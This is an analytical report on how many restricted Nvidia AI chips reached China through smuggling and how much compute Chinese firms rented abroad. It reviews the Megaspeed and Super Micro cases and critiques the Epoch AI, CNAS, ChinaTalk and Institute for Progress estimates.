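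Huang faced questions from members of both chambers in the first week of December. At the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every document about the matter. According to Hendrix's transcript, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked how Huang had spent years raising profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that". Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

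By McGuire's account, Huang answered evasively and said he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. Huang said he became aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China. According to The New York Times, US officials had told Nvidia of their concerns about Megaspeed after the September 2024 inspection. The hearings left open whether Nvidia had ignored signs that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company, and how many chips its customers had sent to each data centre in Southeast Asia.

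### What an independent inventory would settle

Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs. Because Megaspeed is paying for the inventory, it will be weak evidence unless investigators can check it. An independent team would need serial numbers from every supplier, including Aivres, because Nvidia's list may be missing 50,000 chips. The team would have to visit every data centre and warehouse at about the same time, so that nobody could move the same servers from one site to the next. It would also have to switch the machines on, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled auditors with replicas.

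If the team found all 136,000 chips, there would be little reason left to suspect Megaspeed of smuggling them. If tens of thousands were missing and Megaspeed could not document a lawful sale or transfer, diversion would be the most likely explanation, though investigators would still have to show that the chips went to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Bain Capital's data-centre business has removed Megaspeed as a tenant. Some of the hardware may therefore have moved for ordinary reasons, which makes the search harder.

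To identify the real buyer, investigators need bank records, the contracts with Apex and evidence of who gave Megaspeed its instructions. An inventory could not show who the buyer was. If Megaspeed was run from China, or bought the chips on Alibaba's behalf, the original shipments may have broken the 2023 rule even if every chip is still in Southeast Asia.

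## How many chips were smuggled into China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so every published total is an estimate from partial evidence. Epoch AI produced the most detailed one in April 2026. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Two earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's.

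Researchers mostly estimate the size of a hidden trade in one of two ways. They can add up the known cases and divide by the share of the trade they think has been discovered. If the known cases involve 100,000 chips and investigators find a quarter of the trade, the total is 400,000. Or they can count the sellers and multiply by the amount a typical seller handles in a year.

Many of the inputs are guesses, so researchers give each one a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats the process many thousands of times. If the ranges are sensible, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

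### The black market of 2024

In 2023 journalists found smugglers selling tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s that Chinese companies could have stockpiled before the controls. The trade grew after the October 2023 rule ended legal sales of the H800. Allen wrote in testimony to the House science committee that, according to industry sources, large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. That summer the news site The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of completed sales worth more than $100 million. In one reported order, a Chinese company paid $120 million for about 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the eight networks had sold at least 16,000 chips between them.

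According to Epoch AI's summary, *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising online in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. The next month, *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the first estimate based on this reporting in June 2025. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, also searched three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for a server listing and 400 for a card listing, which implies

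57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs.

This number is unreliable because stock figures were available for only some listings on one of the three sites, two brokers may have advertised the same chips, and some of the listings were probably fake. The search would also miss large buyers, who would deal directly with suppliers. Grunewald and Fist sensibly treat the listings as evidence that a market exists, not as a measure of its size.

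Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. According to CNAS, their simulation covers two routes, shell companies and cloud-company fronts, much like those Grunewald and Aird modelled in 2023. For each route, Grunewald and Fist multiply factors such as the number of vendors and each vendor's yearly sales, using press reports as a guide. They then weight the two routes by how likely they think each one is.

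In October 2023 the same two researchers gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The later median estimate is eleven times that number. It is also more than five times the 25,000 chips a year that Grunewald and Aird thought would partly void the controls, although the low end of the range is below 25,000.

### Extending the estimate to 2025

In spring 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk, used a similar simulation to estimate smuggling in 2025. The median was 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 176,000 to 565,000. Zakaria expected smuggling to grow because Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips had become available and the H20 ban in April 2025 had left Chinese companies short of chips for running their models. Adding CNAS's estimate of 140,000 for 2024 gave a two-year total of 452,000.

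That addition counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100, but CNAS's mix included many A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS median to about 103,000 H100e, which would reduce ChinaTalk's total to 415,000. ChinaTalk added the low ends of the two years' ranges, and then the high ends, to get its combined interval of 193,500 to 1,345,000. That interval is too wide unless the estimates for both years are wrong in the same direction and to the same degree.

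A bigger concern is that one piece of news raised Zakaria's median for 2025 by 30%. The median was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, after which he raised the lower bound of his range.

### Scaling up from the known cases

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from chips on sale in China. The first estimate starts with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed.

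| Alleged diversion | H100e | What Epoch AI counts |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | About 80,000 chips, half of them B200s |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first audit, 80% of them B200s |
| Two entries from Singapore | 15,600 | Servers worth $390 million |
| Five sellers and brokers in press reports | 9,200 | Mostly H100s |
| Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor | 3,500 | H100s and A100s |
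| Published total | about 282,000 | The rounded entries add up to slightly less |

Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the list. Epoch AI was careful with some of the smaller cases. For Hao Global, the company in the Houston case, it counts only the 1,776 H100s that the plea agreement indicates reached China, about a quarter of what Hsu originally agreed to buy. It was more generous with Singapore, where the defendants face charges of fraud and not of smuggling. One of those defendants, the chief executive of the cloud company Aperia, has pleaded not guilty, as Grunewald (2026) notes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

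The next step is to discount the list for allegations that may be false or overstated. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China. For Megaspeed it allows anything from none of the 50,000 chips to all of them. Taking the middle of each range and rounding gives:

- Super Micro: 140,000 × 0.75 = 105,000 H100e
- Megaspeed: 110,000 × 0.5 = 55,000 H100e
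- Everything else: 30,000 H100e
- Total: 190,000 H100e

Epoch AI also assumes that the reporting as a whole is about 80% accurate, which brings the total down to 152,000. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that has come to light, for which its central guess is about 25%:

152,000 ÷ 0.25 = 608,000 H100e.

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this method. It combines whole ranges instead of midpoints, so a hand calculation will not match it exactly. Changing only the detection rate gives very different answers:

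| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 H100e |
| 25% | 608,000 H100e |
| 60% | 253,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate accounts for nearly all of the range.

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its estimate on studies of other offences, which put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier sales. This approach is reasonable, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The rate also has to account for cases that the authorities know about but have not made public. In the Super Micro case, for example, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long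 before the indictment.

Epoch AI gives the detection range inconsistently. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably closer to what the simulation used. Simulations often use a lognormal distribution for such inputs, and its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That median is 24.5% for the footnote's interval, matching the figure given there, but 28% for the main text's interval.

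The difference between the two intervals matters if large schemes are easier to find than small ones. If investigators have found every scheme as large as Super Micro's or Megaspeed's, but only a quarter of the chips smuggled in smaller schemes, the two large cases contribute 128,000 H100e after the accuracy discount and the rest contribute 96,000, for a total of 224,000. The overall detection rate would then be 68%, which is within the main text's interval but outside the footnote's. Epoch AI seems too confident in calling it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, because its own assumptions can produce a lower figure.

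Dividing by a low detection rate also magnifies any mistake in the list. With the central values, each H100e on the list adds 3.2 H100e to the total. According to Grunewald, Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. The total would fall from 608,000 to 432,000 if none of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips went to China, and rise to 784,000 if all of them did.

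The Information reported a much larger allegation after Epoch AI's report came out. Two people who know Alice Huang said she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about half of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for both years together. Grunewald cautions that it is unclear how much of the alleged total overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

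Confirming such a case could mean that investigators had found more of the trade than the 25% Epoch AI assumed, without the trade being any larger. Adding the case to the list and dividing by 25% again would therefore be a mistake. For example, if 240,000 H100s were confirmed at the same 80% accuracy, the detected trade would rise from 152,000 to 344,000 H100e, or 57% of the original total of 608,000.

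### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI's second estimate, like CNAS's, multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that only 82% of the trade passes through these sellers. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips. Epoch AI's simulation tends to give a higher total, because a few very large sellers can raise it more than small ones lower it.

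There was less reporting on the number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, while the US ban on the H20 was in force. The evidence for them comes from a *Financial Times* investigation, republished in July 2025 as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Traders openly advertised B200s, H200s and H100s on Chinese social media, and one distributor said "there's no shortage". One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips during the ban.

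Epoch AI converts the newspaper's total of more than $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. At that rate, a full year of smuggling would come to 176,000 H100e, just over a third of the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Either the newspaper missed most of the trade or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

The Super Micro indictment supports the first explanation, if its allegations are true. It alleges that $510 million worth of servers were sent to China in a few weeks of the same period. Epoch AI thinks black-market prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, so those servers alone might have sold for between $765 million and about $1 billion. Super Micro's products featured heavily in the *Financial Times* report, but Epoch AI could not tell how many of the servers in the indictment were also in the report. The newspaper found no suggestion that the server makers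 knew their products were on sale in China.

### Combining the two methods

The seller-based method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000 H100e is an average of the simulated totals from this method and the case-based method, with somewhat more weight on the cases because indictments contain specific quantities.

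Epoch AI acknowledges that the averaging has odd effects. The combined median is closer to the seller-based estimate, even though the other estimate has more weight, because occasional very high totals from either simulation pull the averages up. The interval also narrows, and its low end of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone. A narrower interval is justified to the extent that the two methods make unrelated errors. If each run had picked one of the two totals at random instead of averaging them, the low end would have been roughly 200,000, which is probably the safer figure.

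| Period and unit | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds in 2025, while their total computing power tripled. It assumes that about half of that year's chips were Blackwells, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumes. The two sources differ more on which models were smuggled than on how many chips were.

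These estimates cover chips that physically entered China and exclude offshore rental. Some of the chips may have left again. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, including one that says it has obtained them from Malaysia.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

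Customs records provide a check that does not depend on what smugglers tell journalists. If a server travels from Malaysia to China, both countries should record it. Juniewicz compared the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap could arise if smugglers hid servers from Malaysian customs but declared them in China, where selling them is legal.

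The Super Micro servers on Epoch AI's list provide about 56,000 H100e per billion dollars. At that rate, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 180,000 H100e, or about 90,000 to 120,000 if Chinese customs recorded black-market prices. These figures would mean that roughly a seventh to a quarter of Epoch AI's estimated total went through Malaysia. That share is plausible because other alleged schemes ran through Thailand and Taiwan. But the same trade gap would be about equally consistent with a total of 400,000 or a million H100e.

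Malaysian customs has since found servers shipped under false descriptions. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport, which the shipper had declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October it seized another 30, worth about $12 million and listed in their papers as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Officials would not say where the October shipment was going, and had made no arrests when they announced the seizure. They suspect a network behind five cases that year, with goods worth more than 100 million ringgit (Popular AI, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026). That is roughly $24 million, or 1.5% of the average yearly gap in the trade figures for 2024 and 2025.

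The timing weakens the smuggling explanation. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips only on 14 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025), so for about three-quarters of the period smugglers had less reason to lie to Malaysian customs. They might still have lied to keep shipments out of records that American investigators could see.

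Several innocent explanations could account for part of the gap. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values do not, and the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* follows this convention. Even if freight and insurance added 10% to the price, they would explain only a few hundred million dollars. Differences in classification may explain more, because officials in two countries can put the same machine under different subheadings. The customs heading for computers covers everything from laptops to AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware.

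The most serious alternative explanation for the gap is that China recorded servers as Malaysian because they were made there. Countries generally record imports by country of origin and exports by the destination on the papers. Super Micro's new factory in the Malaysian state of Johor began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). If the factory sold a server to a distributor in Singapore, who then sold it to China, Chinese customs could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore. Such a sale would be legal if the server contained no controlled chips. Until April 2025, the server could also have contained H20s, of which China bought almost $18 billion worth before the ban. If even a small share of those sales took this route, they would account for a large part of the gap.

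Goods in transit cause a similar problem, because a server that never leaves an airport's free-trade zone may not count as a Malaysian export. Officials found the October shipment in such a zone.

These explanations make the $3.2 billion gap a poor estimate of smuggling through Malaysia, but smuggling could still have been far larger than the records of individual shipments suggest. The gap is about 240 times the $13.4 million in openly described shipments that C4ADS traced.

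### How much the agreement is worth

The three estimates agree partly because they share inputs. ChinaTalk takes its whole figure for 2024 from CNAS. Epoch AI's seller-based method uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and largely follows its ranges for their sales. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and the Super Micro case strongly affects both estimates for 2025. Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist also gave Epoch AI feedback on its report. If the newspapers counted the same sellers under several names, all three would be too high.

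Epoch AI's list of diversions is the main new evidence, and it relies heavily on two unresolved cases. ChinaTalk also estimated China's total compute from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and the result was close to its count of chips. But smuggled chips are only about a sixth of that total, so the match is weak evidence of how many were smuggled. The estimates are good evidence that smugglers moved the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s, but they are too weak to support any particular number.

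Traces of the chips in use could eventually provide a more independent check. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. These may show which chips a developer used, but a chip smuggled into China and one rented abroad could leave the same fingerprint. Financial documents can give more detail about where the chips are. According to Chinese filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

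### Records that would narrow the range

Settling the two largest cases would narrow the estimate more than adding many small ones. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, the total could vary by around 220,000 H100e depending on the Super Micro case alone, and by around 350,000 depending on Megaspeed. Liaw's trial, due in 2027, may show how many of the Super Micro servers reached China.

Malaysia's government will review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with the help of customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The review would do most to explain the trade gap if it matched individual shipments with Chinese import records. Monthly totals would also help, because they would show when the gap changed. Ordinary trade would be the likelier cause if the gap opened when the Johor factory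 started shipping, while smuggling would be likelier if the gap jumped when the H20 ban began and shrank after Malaysia introduced permits.

The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on cases that nobody has found. Random checks would make it unnecessary. Suppose inspectors drew 1,000 serial numbers at random from all the controlled chips sold to Southeast Asia and checked whether each chip was where its owner said. If 100 were missing, about 10% of all the controlled chips sold there would be missing, give or take two percentage points. Some of the missing chips might be in storage or in a country other than China, but the result would not depend on a comparison with tax evasion.

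Inspectors would first need a full list of the chips and their owners, which BIS does not have. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. BIS would also need people to do the inspections. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

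## Chinese firms' rental of computing power abroad

The smuggling estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Renting these chips was mostly legal until November 2026, so it produced few court records, and most of the evidence comes from newspaper investigations. The published estimates put Chinese use of rented chips at around a million H100e in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is lower, at 660,000 H100e through 2025, so rental was probably the larger channel, but the rental estimates are even rougher than the smuggling estimates.

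### How a rental works

In a typical rental, one company owns the chips and another trains models on them. TechSpot, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, describes Chinese companies signing long leases or usage agreements with non-Chinese operators, which keep legal control of the hardware. The building that houses the chips may belong to a third party.

Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the companies that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips passed through. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the Californian server maker that has ties to China's Inspur and also supplied Megaspeed. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each (2,304 in all) to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, or roughly $43,000 a chip. The racks arrived in October 2025, and INF Tech uses them from Shanghai for financial AI and drug discovery. INF Tech says it does no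 military research and complies with US export controls.

Financial investors sometimes own the chips. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes a fund that buys AI servers to lease out. Its manager first found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and put them in a Malaysian data centre. One investor, who put in $5 million, recalled being advised to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

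Huang and Lin also described one training job. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. The engineers loaded the data, trained a model and flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

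The company flew the data out because it expected an internet transfer to take months. At 100 megabits a second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days, though a line ten times as fast would need only about a week. The results were much smaller, and a 500-gigabyte model would take about 11 hours to send over the slower line, so only the outbound data was large enough to justify carrying it in suitcases. Engineers in China had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because major changes would be hard to make once the data had left.

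The company and its engineers also tried to avoid attention. The company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began auditing end users more strictly, the data centre asked it to work through a Malaysian company instead. The Chinese company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and owned by an offshore holding company. The engineers had carried all the drives in one suitcase on an earlier trip, but this time they split them between four to avoid raising suspicion at customs.

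Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It said that Malaysian law did not classify Nvidia servers as controlled goods and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. Malaysia introduced its export permits the following month, but they apply to chips leaving the country, and these servers stayed in Malaysia.

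### Lawful rentals and doubtful ones

Rental was mostly lawful because BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, but the US government still discouraged it. In May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would scrap the worldwide chip caps, it also issued guidance, which Huang and Lin describe as a warning that US companies must take steps to stop customers from training Chinese AI models on American chips.

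The warning, read literally, covers much of what Alibaba and ByteDance were renting chips for. Yet according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), Nvidia said in March 2026 that it did not object to a very large ByteDance rental in Malaysia and that the deal was consistent with the export controls. Nvidia evidently did not read the guidance as a ban, and BIS did not publicly contradict the company before the November rule.

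Some arrangements were doubtful even then. Data-centre experts told Asia Times that Chinese companies either buy computing power in Southeast Asia or install their own server cabinets there. Installing cabinets resembles rental because the customer rents floor space, electricity and cooling, but under the October 2023 rule a Chinese tenant could not simply buy the chips to put in them. Alibaba's payments to Megaspeed raise a similar question about leases that the tenant finances.

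Registering a company in Kuala Lumpur breaks no US rule, but an otherwise lawful rental could also become an offence if the host lied about its customers to get the chips. Huang and Lin point out that there are so many intermediaries between Nvidia and the Chinese user that outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone has broken the rules.

The customer's identity mattered too, because end-use controls and sanctions lists still applied. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries. Introl describes a case in which Shenzhen University used an intermediary to spend about $28,000 on Amazon cloud servers with A100s and H100s. Amazon says it complies with all applicable US laws. A purchase of that size hardly affects the compute gap, but some Chinese institutions need only a small amount of computing power.

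In the summer of 2026 a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using the same kinds of chip remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The Next Web reports that the official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department. The alleged remote use may have been an ordinary rental rather than a crime, but the official published no contract that would show which it was.

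According to Introl, a Chinese cloud provider could also legally buy controlled chips for its own data centre in the United States, because the chips would not leave the country. Alibaba has a data centre in Virginia. There is little public evidence of how much Chinese companies used this option.

### The documented deals

| Customer | Host and place | Hardware | Approximate H100e | First reported |
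|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese developer | Unnamed data centre, Malaysia | About 300 servers | Chip model not given | June 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 5,800 | November 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection, near Osaka | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | March 2026 |

If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the three deals with known chips total about 133,000 H100e, two-thirds of which comes from ByteDance's deal.

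TechRepublic reports that the ByteDance cluster has 500 racks and that the whole build-out costs more than $2.5 billion. That is at least $69,000 a chip, compared with Indosat's $43,000, so the total probably includes the building, power supply and networking. Aolani had previously run only about $100 million worth of hardware. Like Megaspeed, it was a small company whose purchases seem to depend on one very large Chinese customer.

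ByteDance also wanted chips in China, and planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the United States allowed the sales. Its rentals abroad therefore seem to be a supplement to chips in China rather than its preferred replacement for them.

The practice extended beyond Southeast Asia. In Tencent's deal, Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2025, agreed to supply the chips for three years for more than $1.2 billion, with options to extend. Introl reports that Datasection also planned a cluster of 10,000 B300s in Sydney, and eventually more than 100,000 Nvidia processors across Japan, Australia and possibly Europe. It is unclear from those plans how many of the chips would serve Chinese customers.

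The *Financial Times* investigation of November 2025 is the best evidence that the largest developers trained their main models abroad. People with direct knowledge of the deployments told the newspaper that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. They said training had moved steadily abroad since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20. According to TechSpot, only portions of the large training runs for Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao took place offshore. The companies increasingly used Chinese chips for inference (running finished models for users).

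Two summaries of the investigation differ on the hardware. TechSpot refers to chips related to the H100 and A100, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20. TechSpot's version is more plausible for training, since a company that could rent any chip abroad would have little reason to choose one that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market.

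DeepSeek was an exception, according to the newspaper's sources. It could still train in China because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the most recent bans. It was also working with Huawei engineers to move future training to domestic chips.

### Estimates of the total

In October 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that China was using the equivalent of about 1 million H100s through foreign clouds and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' summary of the article, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), attributes the figures to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute forecast that China's total compute would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100 equivalents, counting domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

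Remote access would therefore rise from 22% of China's compute to 32%, and would supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China adds. ServerNews lists what the total includes but doesn't explain how the remote part was calculated. The forecast predates the November rule, so it is best read as a projection of what would happen if renting stayed easy. The institute used it to argue for tighter limits.

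ChinaTalk had published its method in the spring, with a median estimate of about 1,026,000 H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria gave each known or suspected group of data centres a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range is narrow because reporters had found the number of chips. The widest range is for a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria used tender documents and press reports to add ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres elsewhere, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

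That multiplier resembles the detection rate in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, and there is just as little evidence for its size. The three deals in the table come to about 133,000 H100e. Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips would add roughly 300,000 if four-fifths of them were B200s, the mix that Epoch AI assumes for the missing chips. Even this generous total is less than half of ChinaTalk's median. Most of the remainder depends on the Johor cluster, less well-documented projects and the allowance for undiscovered projects.

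King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead tried to set limits on the amount. For the upper limit, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that the main American chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million, and then subtracting the compute that American frontier developers use at cloud companies leaves about 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King arrives at about 9 million H100e available for commercial rent.

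Chinese companies could reach that limit only if they rented every available chip. The limit is high enough that supply alone does not rule out even the highest of the other estimates. King's lower figure, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals described in press reports and company statements. King thinks the real number is probably close to this if those reports are accurate.

| Source | Estimate of compute rented by Chinese firms | Basis |
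|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 1.03 million H100e (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Simulation of known and suspected clusters |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million H100e | Reported rentals; all chips available to rent |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 1 million H100e in 2026; 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | Part of a forecast of China's total compute |

The 670,000 figure could overstate current use, because reporters often describe a cluster when a company orders it, months before it starts running. TechRepublic wrote in March 2026 that ByteDance was "set to access" the Aolani chips, and a count that includes such orders covers planned capacity as well as current use. The figure could just as easily be too low, because it leaves out contracts that no reporter has found.

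King cites ChinaTalk's estimate as similar, and both rely on many of the same news reports. Their agreement on hundreds of thousands of H100e is useful, but finding "about 1 million" in three places doesn't make the estimate much more precise. ChinaTalk's figure for all of China's compute is 2.8 million H100e, which is easy to confuse with the Institute for Progress's 2027 forecast for rental alone.

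### Renting compared with smuggling

Tencent's contract comes to about $80,000 a chip over three years, or roughly $3 an hour if the chips are always available. At Epoch AI's estimated black-market markup, a smuggled Blackwell chip would cost about $65,000 to $87,000, or 1.5 to 2 times Indosat's price. The buyer of a smuggled chip must also pay for a building, electricity and repairs, but still has the chip after three years. Renting was therefore probably cheaper for a company that expected to replace its chips quickly.

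By the autumn of 2026, both smuggling chips and renting them abroad were getting harder. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million. The price per chip depends on how many chips the rack held. It presumably held fewer than 72, because 72 would put the price at about $39,000 a chip, less than Megaspeed apparently paid through legal channels. The price would be $87,500 a chip if the rack held four eight-chip servers, and $350,000 if it held one.

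Rental prices for B300s fell once the new rule took effect. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute as saying on 25 November that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". A smuggler's stock becomes more valuable when China loses other sources of supply, while a host in Malaysia that loses its Chinese customers has to find new ones. The fall suggests that Chinese demand had mattered to these hosts, but the price data cover only a few days and could also reflect new B300s coming into service.

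A rented cluster is easier to keep running than one built from smuggled chips. The host can get replacement parts and technical help from Nvidia, which says it does not service smuggled products. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well engineers outside the company can repair its hardware, and therefore how many smuggled chips work in large clusters. One failure can interrupt a training run across thousands of chips, though a few broken servers would matter little to a university running small jobs.

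Renting also makes it easier to get many identical chips in one place. ByteDance's 36,000 chips at Aolani are about 15 times as many as in the largest single black-market order that The Information described in 2024. They also provide more computing power than one customer could buy under licence. King reports that H200 licences limit each customer to 75,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 75,000 H100s, while the Aolani cluster is equivalent to about 90,000. Before November 2026, no such limit applied to renting.

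ChinaTalk nevertheless doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This looks like a mistake if it refers to the distance from China. The chips in a training cluster need fast links to each other, but the engineers controlling them can be thousands of kilometres away, as the investigation into Alibaba and ByteDance indicates. Latency does make it hard to combine clusters in Johor, Jakarta and Osaka into one, so a million H100e scattered across many data centres cannot do everything that a single cluster of that size could.

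A reader who commented on ChinaTalk's estimate suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. A developer could still train on public web pages abroad, but it might have to keep its customers' records in China. The restrictions would also make it harder to answer Chinese users' questions from a foreign data centre. This fits TechSpot's account of companies training models abroad and running them at home. Using smuggled chips in China avoids the problem because the data never leaves the country.

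Smugglers have to hide a crime, but Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad also often kept their names out of contracts, even though renting was legal. The Next Web reports that the chip buyers rarely identified their Chinese clients. The Chinese companies may have worried that publicity would lead Washington to change the law. Still, a rental normally leaves the chips at a known address with an operator that investigators can question.

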